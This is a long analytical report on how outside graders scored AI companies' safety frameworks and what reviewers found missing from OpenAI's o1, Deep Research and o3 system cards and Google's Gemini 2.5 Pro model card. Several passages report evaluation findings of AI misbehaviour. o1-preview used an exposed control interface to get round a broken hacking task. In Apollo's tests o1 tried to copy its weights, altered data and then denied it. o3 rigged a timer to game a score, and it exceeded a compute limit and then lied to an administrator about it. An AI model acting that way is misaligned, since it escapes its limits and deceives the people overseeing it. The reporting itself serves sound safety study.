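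Google DeepMind's overall score was still 20% after version 3.0, partly because it gained points elsewhere. Its score for covering known risks was 75% in the paper, compared with 25% in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a July score sheet that uses SaferAI's criteria.

SaferAI could separate the two causes by scoring the 2024 frameworks under the 2025 rules. Without those scores, the fall is poor evidence that either company became less careful. The rises are more informative, because Meta and xAI gained points even though SaferAI now counted fewer documents. Meta went from 14% to 22%, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), and xAI went from nothing to 18%. Both companies had published frameworks in February 2025.

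Some scores changed even when the company's framework did not. Meta's score for risk identification was 33% on the July sheet and 23% in the paper, although the paper records new frameworks only from Google DeepMind and xAI during the analysis. Whenever one company updated its framework, SaferAI rechecked the other companies' scores for consistency, which may explain the difference. A different score in a later edition therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the company changed its framework.

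### What the ratings say about o1, o3, Gemini and R1

None of the 65 criteria grades the safety report on a particular model. OpenAI, for example, scored 90% for its account of elicitation because it set out several methods and described them with some expertise. That is a good reason to expect strong elicitation in its tests, but readers need the o3 system card and the outside testers' accounts to find out whether o3's tests included it.

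The o-series appears in the scoring only as a unit of measurement, and the scoring doesn't assess whether o1 or o3 was dangerous. OpenAI's threshold for AI systems that improve themselves refers to an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3. A model would cross it if such advances took a fifth of the time they took in 2024, and this pace lasted for several months. SaferAI gave OpenAI some credit for including a number.

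SaferAI's criterion on telling the public about risks is the one most closely related to safety reports. OpenAI scored 75% because it had committed to publishing, for major releases, the scope of its tests, the results in each risk category and the reasons for its decision. Google DeepMind scored 25% because it named the capabilities it tracks but did not commit to publishing system cards or other public risk assessments. SaferAI scored a version of Google DeepMind's framework that came out after Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the low score helps explain why critics of that launch relied on Google's promises to governments instead of the framework.

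xAI also scored 75% on this criterion. Yet Stelling and colleagues themselves cite xAI as a company that did not follow through, since it released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its evaluation results.

None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, so all scored 0% on this criterion. OpenAI included outside findings in its system cards for o1 and o3, but nothing in its framework prevented it from influencing how those findings were presented.

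SaferAI gave DeepSeek no score because DeepSeek had not published a framework to grade. The missing score is not a zero, and readers can't infer anything about R1 itself from it.

### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman scored companies in several categories and combined the weighted scores into an overall percentage. He used a wider range of evidence than SaferAI, including model cards and safety research. Stelling and colleagues report that he gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%.

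Google DeepMind's AI Lab Watch score happens to be the same as its SaferAI score, while Meta's is 16 points lower. SaferAI gave Meta credit for publishing concrete threat scenarios and promising to monitor released models. Those promises counted for much less in Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch scores, which also covered what each company had tested and researched.

In autumn 2024, soon after o1-preview launched, Stein-Perlman compared the companies' dangerous capability evaluations. He looked at which threats the tests covered, how well they drew out a model's capabilities, how much each company had published about its methods and results, and whether outside evaluators could test a model before its release. He put Google DeepMind first, OpenAI level with Anthropic or slightly ahead, and Meta far behind. Google DeepMind had the best coverage and the clearest methods, but it was the worst of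 the top three at giving outsiders early access.

Under his demanding standard for elicitation, testers should give the model tools, let it reason at length and train it on similar tasks. They should also read records of its attempts to see why it failed, then fix any spurious failures or at least report how common they were. METR's estimate for o1 is an example of what he wanted companies to disclose. He accepted easier tests or weaker elicitation if they would still give warning well before a model became dangerous.

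Stein-Perlman acknowledged a large gap in the comparison. It mostly recorded whether a company followed good practices, and he had not worked out which individual tests were good, though he thought one good test was worth more than many bad ones. He turned to that problem in 2025 with a review of the companies' evaluation reports and a second website, AI Safety Claims.

Stein-Perlman stopped updating AI Lab Watch in September 2025, months after o1, R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had come out. The site's scores therefore don't reflect any improvement in later safety reports. Researchers still use the totals, which are current only to 2025.

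### Disputes over the scores

AI Lab Watch depended on Stein-Perlman's judgment alone. He endorsed his 2024 ranking only weakly and said reasonable people disagreed with it. He also withdrew a criticism of Anthropic after realising he had misread an ambiguous passage in its policy. A single grader applies the same standard to every company, and Stein-Perlman explained his reasons, which let others correct him. But without a second grader, nobody can tell how much the scores depend on who applies the criteria.

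SaferAI has more reviewers, but its scores also involve judgment, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They also disclose a conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Readers can check G42's score against the published reasoning, but it deserves more suspicion than the others.

The choice of weights is a more serious problem because it affects who comes first. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, 34% to 33%, thanks to its governance score. Without governance, the other three dimensions average 29.3% for Anthropic and 32.7% for OpenAI. If governance has weight *w* and the other dimensions share the rest equally, Anthropic's lead in points is:

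14*w* − 3.33(1 − *w*)

This is positive only if *w* is above about 19%. SaferAI uses 25%, which is reasonable, but someone who cared mainly about technical safeguards could choose 15% and put OpenAI first. Meta's lead over Google DeepMind also depends on governance, since the two have the same average on the other three dimensions.

Leaving out weights does not solve the problem. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven unweighted criteria but acknowledges they are unlikely to be equally important. Readers who disagree with SaferAI's weights can at least recalculate the totals from its published scores.

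A weighted average also lets a company make up for a missing commitment with good marks elsewhere. The criterion on halting development when safeguards are inadequate is worth about 3.3% of the total, so a company that scored 50% on it could delete the commitment and lose only 1.6 points. In February 2026, after SaferAI had finished its assessment, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. In July 2026, the AI Safety Index reviewers said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such commitments, Axios reported. Readers who consider a pause commitment essential can check that criterion separately.

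Google DeepMind objected that the July 2025 ratings left out much of its safety work, according to Semafor. It has a point, since a company can do more than it promises. A company can also do less than it promises, or set its thresholds so high that they never matter, and SaferAI's method would not detect either. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices companies ought to commit to in public. This reply has some force because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A written promise may therefore have legal consequences that an internal practice does not.

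Both graders concentrate on catastrophic risks, so most of what an ordinary user would notice about a model, such as invented facts or biased answers, hardly affects their scores. This limit is sensible for SaferAI, because the frameworks it rates deal with catastrophic risks, but a low rating is not evidence that a company's chatbot is unsafe for everyday use.

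## What gaps did reviewers find in OpenAI's reports on o1, Deep Research and o3?

The company scorecards mostly did not cover OpenAI's safety report on the finished o1. It came out too late for the first AI Safety Index, and SaferAI's later rules excluded it. Commentators did read it closely, and much of their criticism was about which version of the model OpenAI had tested.

### The first o1 report, September 2024

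On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. The same day it advertised benchmark scores for o1, a stronger model that the public could not yet use, and titled the accompanying safety report *OpenAI o1 System Card*. Readers on an online forum soon complained that they could not easily tell which of the three models a result described.

The reviewers were right about the names, but the main tables are clearer than the complaint suggests. In them, OpenAI attributed its scores to o1-preview, o1-mini or an older model, never to the unreleased o1. The surrounding text is less precise. In a passage on social bias, for example, OpenAI wrote that "o1" was less likely to answer that it didn't know, but the scores belong to o1-preview. OpenAI also wrote that its evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models", which could suggest that it had tested all three. By December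 it was calling the September document the o1-preview and o1-mini system card, which is a better title.

Readers also asked which model versions OpenAI had used in the jailbreak tests. Human testers had written most of their jailbreaks against earlier versions of o1-preview and GPT-4o, and OpenAI then ran the same prompts on the newer versions. If later safety training covered those prompts, the newer versions would resist them better than new ones. OpenAI's other results give this worry some support. When outside groups used automated methods that repeatedly reworked a refused request to try to get an answer, o1-preview resisted only 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%.

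OpenAI was more careful about checkpoints in its dangerous capability evaluations. It disclosed that it had tested a "near-final" o1-preview, and noted where the final version did better. The final version solved 43% of the high-school hacking exercises, compared with 26.7% for the near-final one.

OpenAI also described an incident that few outsiders would otherwise have learned about. In one hacking exercise, o1-preview was meant to attack a system and find hidden text, but a bug had kept the system from starting. The model scanned the network and found an exposed control interface on the machine that ran the tests. It used the interface to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the hidden text. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign but acknowledged elements of power seeking, since the model had gathered extra resources to reach a goal that seemed impossible.

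### Did OpenAI test the o1 it released?

When OpenAI released the finished o1 on 5 December, the analyst Dylan Patel pointed out on social media that it scored worse than o1-preview on several of OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that OpenAI had reduced the model's thinking time or compressed it too heavily. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version.

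Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made this the main point of his long review, *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He had already finished a draft when he learned of Roon's explanation, and had found many of the scores hard to believe. On the nuclear and autonomy tests, o1 showed almost no improvement over o1-preview, and it did worse on the hacking exercises, yet people who used o1 found it clearly better. He concluded that OpenAI had published a report labelled "o1" about a substantially weaker model.

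The hacking results show why the comparison looked strange. Each figure below is the share of exercises the model solved at least once in 12 attempts.

| Version tested | Report | High school | College | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, near-final | September 2024 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final | September 2024 | 43% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, updated method | December 2024 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
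| o1, near-final | December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% |

OpenAI said o1 scored lower than o1-preview largely because o1-preview was better at following instructions. Roon similarly wrote that the dangerous capability evaluations had used an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". When another user asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the document, Roon answered that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these reports. He added that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities.

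Roon was posting informally, and he said he did not know why OpenAI had not communicated this better. On the morning of 11 December, Mowshowitz sent OpenAI his draft and asked which results described the released o1. He had received no substantive reply by the afternoon of 13 December. OpenAI should have been able to say quickly which model it had tested, though two and a half days is not long for a company to reply during a run of product launches.

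The report supports Mowshowitz's main charge, with some corrections. OpenAI stated at the start of its dangerous capability section that it had tested a near-final o1 and that the production model's exact scores might differ, though Mowshowitz wrote as if it had given no notice that the tested model was out of date. But a reader would take that statement for a routine caution. OpenAI did not warn that the released model followed instructions noticeably better, and unlike in September, it did not add the final version's hacking scores.

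OpenAI noted in the section on persuasion that its o1-preview results now came from the final, released version of that model. This makes the comparison worse, because the December report compared a finished o1-preview with an unfinished o1. Readers who compared the columns directly would underestimate how much the new model had improved. OpenAI also wrote that the new hacking scores for o1-preview differed "slightly" from September's because it had updated its method, although the college-level score had risen from 0% to 25%.

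Mowshowitz went beyond the evidence when he concluded that the refusal and jailbreak tests had also used the older checkpoint. OpenAI's "near-final" notice covers only the dangerous capability evaluations, and Roon mentioned only "some" of the benchmarks. OpenAI did not specify which checkpoint it used for the ordinary safety tests.

OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 included newer scores for o1, but they do not settle the question. They came from the latest version of o1, so any changes could be due to updates after the launch. On the hard set of harmful prompts, o1 still scored 92%. Its rate of invented answers to questions about people had fallen from 20% to 16%. Another test checked whether o1 would withhold a phrase forbidden by the system message when a lower-ranking developer message tried to make it say the phrase. It succeeded 89% of the time, up from 70%.

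A smaller gap is that OpenAI's reports leave unclear why its deception monitor flagged 0.79% of answers in September but 0.17% in December. OpenAI was inconsistent about whether the December figure was for o1 or o1-preview, and both reports give the same total of 102,443 answers. OpenAI may have run the same prompts on the new model, or it may have sorted the old answers again with different categories. The fall would be evidence that o1 deceived people less only if OpenAI ran the prompts on the new model. OpenAI's 92% accuracy figure is for the monitor on a small set of examples, not for the answers, as Mowshowitz thought. The monitor could therefore have missed deceptive answers, and the reports do not show how many.

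### Why a weaker test version matters

An outdated checkpoint makes an existing problem worse. Suppose that S is the score in a test, A is the score that the tested version could have reached with perfect elicitation, and R is the same for the version released. Leaving aside luck and contamination, S cannot exceed A. If the released version is stronger, A is also below R, so:

S ≤ A ≤ R

To show that the model stays under a threshold T, OpenAI needs R < T. A score below T does not establish this, because both gaps could hide additional capability. Roon's defence is therefore mistaken. Testing a weaker checkpoint would merely undersell the product in a showcase, but it is a poor way to certify that a model is not dangerous.

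A developer can allow for the gaps by leaving a large enough safety margin between the result that triggers an alarm and the threshold itself. The final version of o1-preview scored 4.8 percentage points higher than the near-final version on the professional hacking tests and 16.3 points higher on the high-school ones. OpenAI gave no estimate of this difference for o1. It also gave no numerical cutoff for the Medium cyber rating alongside the hacking results, so readers cannot work out how large the margin was.

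METR estimated that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, which suggests that poor elicitation could have a larger effect than the change of checkpoint. If a model succeeded on 40 of 100 attempts, for example, about 42 of its 60 failures would be spurious. If fixing the tools turned half of those into successes, the success rate would rise to 61%. The real gain might be smaller, because a model that gets past a tool error may still fail for a genuine reason, and some problems that METR counted as spurious may be hard to fix. METR also did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, though OpenAI could have told it.

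Mowshowitz assumed that METR had tested the finished o1, and he used METR's results to show how weak OpenAI's checkpoint was. OpenAI's report states that METR also had an earlier checkpoint, which weakens his explanation but adds to his worry about poor elicitation. If an unfinished o1 could match people working for two hours once METR had adapted its scaffold, poor elicitation may explain some of the flat results in OpenAI's own autonomy tests. The comparison is only suggestive because METR used different tasks.

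OpenAI came closer to an upper bound in biology, where it gave some expert testers a version of o1 without refusal training. Specialists from the company Signature Science tried 34 scenarios for designing new chemical or biological weapons with it, and rated 22 as Medium risk, 12 as Low and none as High. Giving testers an advantage over users is a sensible way to cover some of the unknown gap, but it cannot make up for a weaker underlying checkpoint.

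Mowshowitz thought that o1 might deserve a Medium risk rating in more categories than OpenAI had acknowledged, but he would have been surprised if it had reached High. OpenAI could release a Medium model under its own framework, so the error he suspected would not have blocked the launch. He mainly feared that the same mistakes would one day lead OpenAI to rate a High model as Medium.

### What outsiders found in o1

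The outside tests were the best part of the December report, and Mowshowitz exempted them from his verdict that o1 had no proper system card. METR measured how the model compared with people on long tasks, which OpenAI's own tests did not do. METR also reported that o1 worked out the rules of a complex environment by experiment, a reasoning task that it had never seen a public model solve.

Apollo Research tested o1 for scheming by giving it a goal, usually with an instruction to pursue it strongly, and then letting it discover that its developer or user wanted something else. The model could adopt the intended goal, openly ignore it, or secretly pursue its own. Besides the attempts to switch off oversight, o1 tried to copy its own weights elsewhere in 2% of the relevant cases. In another test, it secretly altered data to serve its goal in 19% of cases, compared with 6% without the strong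 instruction. When Apollo questioned it afterwards, o1 nearly always denied what it had done or invented an explanation.

Apollo built the scenarios to make scheming the best strategy, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. Apollo thought catastrophic outcomes were unlikely because o1 did not seem capable enough as an agent, but added that its tests had not measured this risk directly. OpenAI also did not say which checkpoint Apollo tested.

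The government institutes shared their findings with OpenAI before the launch and published their joint results on 18 December, almost two weeks after it. NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, which compares o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | o1 | Best of the other models |
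|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking exercises | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking exercises at apprentice level | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models, average gain | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks | 57% | 58% |

On the American institute's biology questions, o1 also scored about as well as the best of the other models. The British institute did not publish its biology results. Overall, the two institutes considered o1 about as capable as the reference models, except in cryptography, where it solved three exercises that none of the others had solved. They warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error.

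The institutes' version of o1 also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but thought that a version better suited to tools might do better on many tests. They made no claims about other versions. Two government teams met similar problems and also got mixed results, which is good evidence that OpenAI's weak hacking scores were not simply the result of careless testing. Readers also can't learn what the released o1 could do from any of the published agent tests, because OpenAI used a near-final model, METR an earlier one, and the institutes an unspecified version with known faults.

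In the podcast episode *OpenAI's o1 System Card, Literally Migraine Inducing*, recorded three days after the launch, the hosts called the whole report a "marketing gimmick" and a press release in disguise. The repeated praise for o1 as OpenAI's "most robust" family of models fits that description. But a press release would hardly include Apollo's results, or those from Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking contests. Gray Swan's contestants got harmful text out of o1 in 6% of attempts, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed this to o1 giving longer and more detailed answers once someone got past its refusals.

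### Deep Research: a late warning

The complaint about Deep Research was that its system card came late. OpenAI released the product to subscribers of its most expensive plan on 2 February 2025 but didn't publish the card until 25 February. In Fortune, Nolan and Kahn cited this delay as a precedent when they criticized Google over the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A company that publishes its report late may have finished its safety work before launch, but the public can't examine that work before using the product. In this case, the late report warned that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A model that could do this would cross OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI recalled the warning in its o3 report two months later. Outside biosecurity experts would have wanted to know this on launch day, since OpenAI itself urged society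 to prepare, for example by improving the physical security of dangerous materials.

The Deep Research report also contains OpenAI's longer discussion of contamination by web browsing. The o3 report refers readers back to it instead of repeating it, so anyone assessing o3 needs both documents.

### How long did testers have with o3?

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI launched o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. Its sources were eight people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers (TechBriefly, *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns*, 2025). They said the tests had become less thorough and that fewer resources went to reducing risks (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week with o3, and one source called the approach "reckless" (Windows Central,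 *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*).

The most striking comparison, with GPT-4's six months of testing, may exaggerate the change. Six months was the whole testing period, while the figures for o3 describe how long particular testers had access. OpenAI could in principle test a model for months and still give each outside group only a few days. The sources were anonymous, so readers could not check how much of the work each had seen.

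METR posted its results on 16 April, the day o3 launched, as METR's archive shows. In a passage quoted by TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had done its evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds. It expected more work on elicitation to produce higher scores. It also thought that testing a model's capabilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risks.

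Judging by OpenAI's reports, METR had about as much time to test o3 and o4-mini as it had with the first reasoning models. Its work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days. In 2024, METR received an early o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and stopped testing on 9 September. That gave it about two weeks with the series, but only six days with o1-preview itself. OpenAI gave no dates for METR's work on the finished o1, so readers cannot use the reports to check whether METR had longer with that model.

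Two weeks was already too short for METR's tests of o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024. METR found that the two models did not exceed the best public model, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do. A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised their performance substantially, and only a small share of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits, so METR needed more time to find out where the improvement would stop.

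Checking for cheating can also take testers time, as the o3 results show. METR caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its task attempts, but the cheating was concentrated in certain tasks. When asked to make a piece of graphics-chip code run faster, o3 instead tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time. METR scored successful cheats as failures and estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A tester who missed the cheating would have overestimated the length of task o3 could complete.

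TechBriefly reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the company's balance between speed and thoroughness. Critics had also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of the final models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company replied that the two were nearly identical. That may have been true of o3, but it isn't always true. In OpenAI's own September 2024 report, the final o1-preview solved almost three times as many professional hacking exercises as the near-final version.

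### What the o3 report covered

The o3 report, published days after the newspaper story, improved on this point. OpenAI tested intermediate checkpoints but also ran a final set of automated evaluations on the versions it intended to release, called launch candidates. The biology section labels some scores as coming from the launch candidate and others as coming from a version trained to answer even unsafe requests. Mowshowitz had asked for this kind of clarity in December.

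The new procedure covers only tests that a computer can run and grade. For o1, OpenAI had listed ten biological and chemical evaluations. In one, six biologists used the model for a week to answer difficult questions, and in another, 46 experts compared its answers with those of human specialists. The equivalent list for o3 has four evaluations, all question sets in which the model's answers are compared with a rubric or an expert baseline. Automated tests are quick to repeat on a final version, which helps when the schedule is short, but they cannot measure what an expert might achieve by working with the model for several days.

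Outside testers still worked mostly with unfinished versions. OpenAI wrote that they received both early checkpoints and the launch candidates, but specified that METR had evaluated earlier checkpoints. To test how the models respond to images, OpenAI gave red teamers several checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini and pooled each model's results, so the scores describe a mixture of versions. OpenAI also gave the American and British institutes early access, but its account of the outside findings lists only the subjects the institutes covered and none of their results.

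OpenAI did summarise substantial outside work. Apollo found that o3 and o4-mini schemed less often than o1, but still deceived people in tasks that resembled ordinary work. In one test, the model had 100 units of computing credit for an urgent job and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original amount. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 on 36 hacking challenges. The model solved 23, but none of the four hard ones. OpenAI also gave METR some internal results and helped METR interpret its own results. OpenAI had not described this kind of cooperation in the o1 report.

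### Did o3-pro need its own report?

In June 2025 OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 that spends longer on each answer. OpenAI published no separate system card for it and referred readers to o3's, saying that both products used the same underlying model.

Mowshowitz had raised the same issue six months earlier about o1 pro, a stronger mode that OpenAI launched alongside o1. He could not tell from the December report whether anyone had tested it. He expected o1 pro to do considerably better than METR's two-hour figure, perhaps four hours or more.

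OpenAI's position is reasonable for properties that depend mainly on training. Extra thinking time does not give the model new facts about viruses, so an evaluation of what it knows should carry over fairly well. The position is much less convincing for tasks that reward persistence, because the product is designed to think longer. OpenAI itself had warned that longer runs could bring out behaviour its tests had missed, and had attributed part of o3's gain on hacking exercises to longer runs.

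The existing tests may have covered some of the difference between o3 and o3-pro. OpenAI counted a hacking exercise as solved if o3 succeeded in any of 12 attempts, which is generous compared with the one answer a user gets. Multiple-choice biology tests and tests that score a single run have no such allowance. OpenAI's voluntary promises require reports on "significant" releases, but it is unclear whether a slower, stronger setting of an existing model counts as one. OpenAI could have answered most of the objection with a short addendum giving o3-pro's scores on the automated tests it had already built for o3.

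## What happened when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about its safety tests until 16 April. OpenAI had been about as late with its report on Deep Research, but at first only subscribers to its most expensive plan could use that product. Gemini 2.5 Pro was free to use, and Google said it led common benchmarks. Transformer said it knew of no more significant model released without any safety information.

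### Three weeks without a report

Within days of the launch, the newsletter Transformer accused Google of breaking its promises. It also worried that, without a report, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model at all. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to be better than those models. Google DeepMind had not replied to Transformer's request for comment by the time the newsletter was published, whereas OpenAI had at least answered its questions about the tests of Deep Research.

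On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had run "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release, and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental". As TIME later summarised her explanation, Google used such releases to try out a model in a limited way and collect feedback. It would publish a model card with the results of safety tests it had already run when the production version launched.

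Google had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn published their article in Fortune. They had also asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google did not answer, though it had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini.

Google published the model card a week later. The next day, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google called any suggestion that it had broken a commitment "inaccurate". The company promised a fuller safety report "once per model family".

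### What critics saw in the first card

Most of the first card described the model and compared its benchmark scores with its rivals' scores. Only five safety results had numbers, all from automated tests, and Google gave each one as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke Google's content rules in text 3.6 percentage points less often. Readers cannot judge that figure without the starting rate, because it would mean nine tenths fewer violations if the old rate was 4% but less than one tenth fewer if it was 40%. OpenAI, by contrast, had reported the actual rates for o1 and GPT-4o.

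Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager documentation" and saw it as part of a race to the bottom. He was most concerned about what it left out, such as results from red teamers who had tried to get instructions for biological weapons out of the model. He thought that Google might have released the model before finishing its tests, and that the tests might still be unfinished. He also thought Google might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until all users had access.

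Bankston also objected to Google's plan for one full report per model family. Developers often train a released model further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity, and the new version can behave very differently from the original. Under the plan, the public might never see tests of these specialised versions.

TechCrunch gathered similar criticism in *Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*. Its experts included Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group that reposted the headline. Critics complained that the results lacked detail and came late, and that Google had not mentioned its own Frontier Safety Framework.

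The last complaint does not quite match the surviving copy of the 16 April card, where one bullet point lists evaluations under the framework as a type of test Google had carried out. Google may have added the bullet point after first posting the card, or the critics may have missed it. But it contains no results, so readers still could not tell whether the model had come near any of the framework's thresholds.

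### Four versions of the report

Google revised and extended the document several times, and reviewers graded different versions.

| Published | Document | What it added | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | Model card, six to eight pages | Benchmarks and five automated safety scores | Bankston and TechCrunch's experts |
| 28 April | Model card, 17 pages | Dangerous capability evaluations, a mention of outside testers | AI Safety Index, July 2025 (this version or the next) |
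| 9 May | Model card, 17 pages | Scores for an updated model, some recalculated results | AI Safety Index, July 2025 (this version or the last) |
| Late June | Model card for the finished version, and a technical report | Coverage of the whole 2.5 family | Academic reviewers |

Accounts differ even on the length of the first version. Kahn and Nolan counted six pages and TIME counted eight. The surviving copy has a cover and seven numbered pages, the last of which holds only a few bullet points, so both counts are defensible.

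The 17-page version addressed much of the April criticism. Google's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without added safeguards, and sets an alert threshold well below each level as an early warning. In the May card, Google reported results for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and deceptive behaviour. It concluded that the model had reached none of the critical levels, though it had reached the alert threshold for helping people carry out major cyberattacks. Google said it would test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

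This warning applied to the model released in March. As with Deep Research, the delay mattered because anyone could use the model, in this case for over a month, before the public learned of the warning.

The May card also shows how provisional the first safety scores were. The figures below compare the same March model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, in percentage points. A minus sign in the first three rows means fewer violations.

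| Automated test | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in text | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Violations in other languages | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Violations in answers about images | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +12.6 | +4.3 |

Google said it had improved its tests, including the automatic grader, and that the new scores were not comparable with those in earlier cards. Better tests are a legitimate reason to revise scores, but four fifths of the reported improvement on images disappeared within a month, as did about two thirds of the improvement in following instructions. Without the underlying rates or the test prompts, outsiders cannot tell which set of figures is more accurate.

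Google reran the five automated safety tests and a child safety check for the updated model it released in May. The only dangerous capability evaluations it repeated were some of the cyber tests. It reasoned that the March model had stayed below the other alert thresholds, so a slightly newer version was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google had also removed the April model card's promise to publish regular reports on dangerous capabilities, and now wrote that it might update model cards "from time-to-time".

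Google did publish the technical report it had promised. The report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers the whole model family and compares it with Gemini 1.5 and 2.0. The model card for the finished version of 2.5 Pro refers readers to the report for technical details.

### Was the release experimental?

Doshi's explanation works only if the release was limited. A company that gives an unfinished model to a small group can watch how people use it, fix problems and withdraw it if necessary. Many safety researchers would approve of such a staged release, and it would be odd to demand a full report before it began.

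However, Google had not limited the release in this way. According to TIME, the company had offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, days before Doshi spoke. Google said in a post on X that it wanted to get its most intelligent model "into more people's hands asap". Kahn and Nolan described narrower access in mid-April, through two Google products with some limits on use, but also said Google was making the model widely available to American college students. Even by their account, a member of the public could easily have used it.

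Google's own documents weaken the argument further. The benchmark scores in the "Preview" card of 16 April came from the model that Google had released in March as "Experimental". In May Google changed the names and explained in a footnote that the earlier card's "Preview" model was the March one. PauseAI also describes the two as essentially the same. Google therefore relabelled the model and wrote the card between 25 March and 16 April, but it released no new production model that would explain the delay.

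Labeling a model "experimental" could usefully warn people that it may be unreliable, but the label doesn't reduce the risks that dangerous capability evaluations are meant to measure. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack gets the same help from the model whether or not it has that label.

### Which promises did Google break?

Critics relied mainly on the White House and Seoul commitments, and to a lesser extent on the G7 code. They accused Google of publishing late, publishing too little, and refusing to say who had tested the model.

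The most obvious charge is that Google's report was late, but this is also the hardest to prove from the texts because none of them sets a deadline. Google probably kept to the literal wording of its promise, since it did deliver a report, but went against its purpose. A promise to report on each significant public release is of little use if the company may choose any later date. The White House text also asks for the results of tests on the model's "fitness for deployment", which people need most when the model is deployed.

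The White House list of contents is a firmer test. The April card included some safety evaluations and a short description of the model's limitations, such as invented facts and unnecessary refusals. It had no results on dangerous capabilities, which the list calls for unless publishing them would be irresponsible. Google published such results twelve days later, so it evidently did not consider them too dangerous to release. The list also calls for a discussion of societal risks such as bias, and for the results of adversarial testing, or red teaming. Neither the April nor the May card discusses bias, and both mention red teaming without giving results.

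The first Seoul commitment is to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI argues that Google violated the spirit of this commitment because it published late and did not mention outside testing in its first report. This argument is weak because a company can assess a model on time and report on it late, and "as appropriate" lets the company decide whether to use outside evaluators.

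It is unclear whether Google had finished its dangerous capability evaluations by 25 March. The spokesperson's statement of 2 April did not mention them. In the April card, Google listed them among the activities it had held "prior to release". In the May card, it omitted that phrase and wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

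Google's method allows this kind of inference. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the corresponding critical level. The assumption held for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by a smaller margin than before, since the model set off one alert. The missing phrase may just have been dropped in editing, and Google may have finished every test before the launch. Google could settle the matter by publishing its test dates.

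PauseAI's strongest charge concerns the eighth Seoul commitment, which was to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risks. Google did not mention outside testers in its first model card and did not answer Fortune's questions about government testing. This commitment has no deadline either, but Google went five months without making a disclosure that needed only one sentence.

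### What Google disclosed about outside testers

On 28 April Google added to the model card that "third party external testers" had examined the model. It did not name them, and the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reported only Google's own results. Google's experts had judged the model's answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but the company left the chemical questions to the outside testers, so the section did not include those results.

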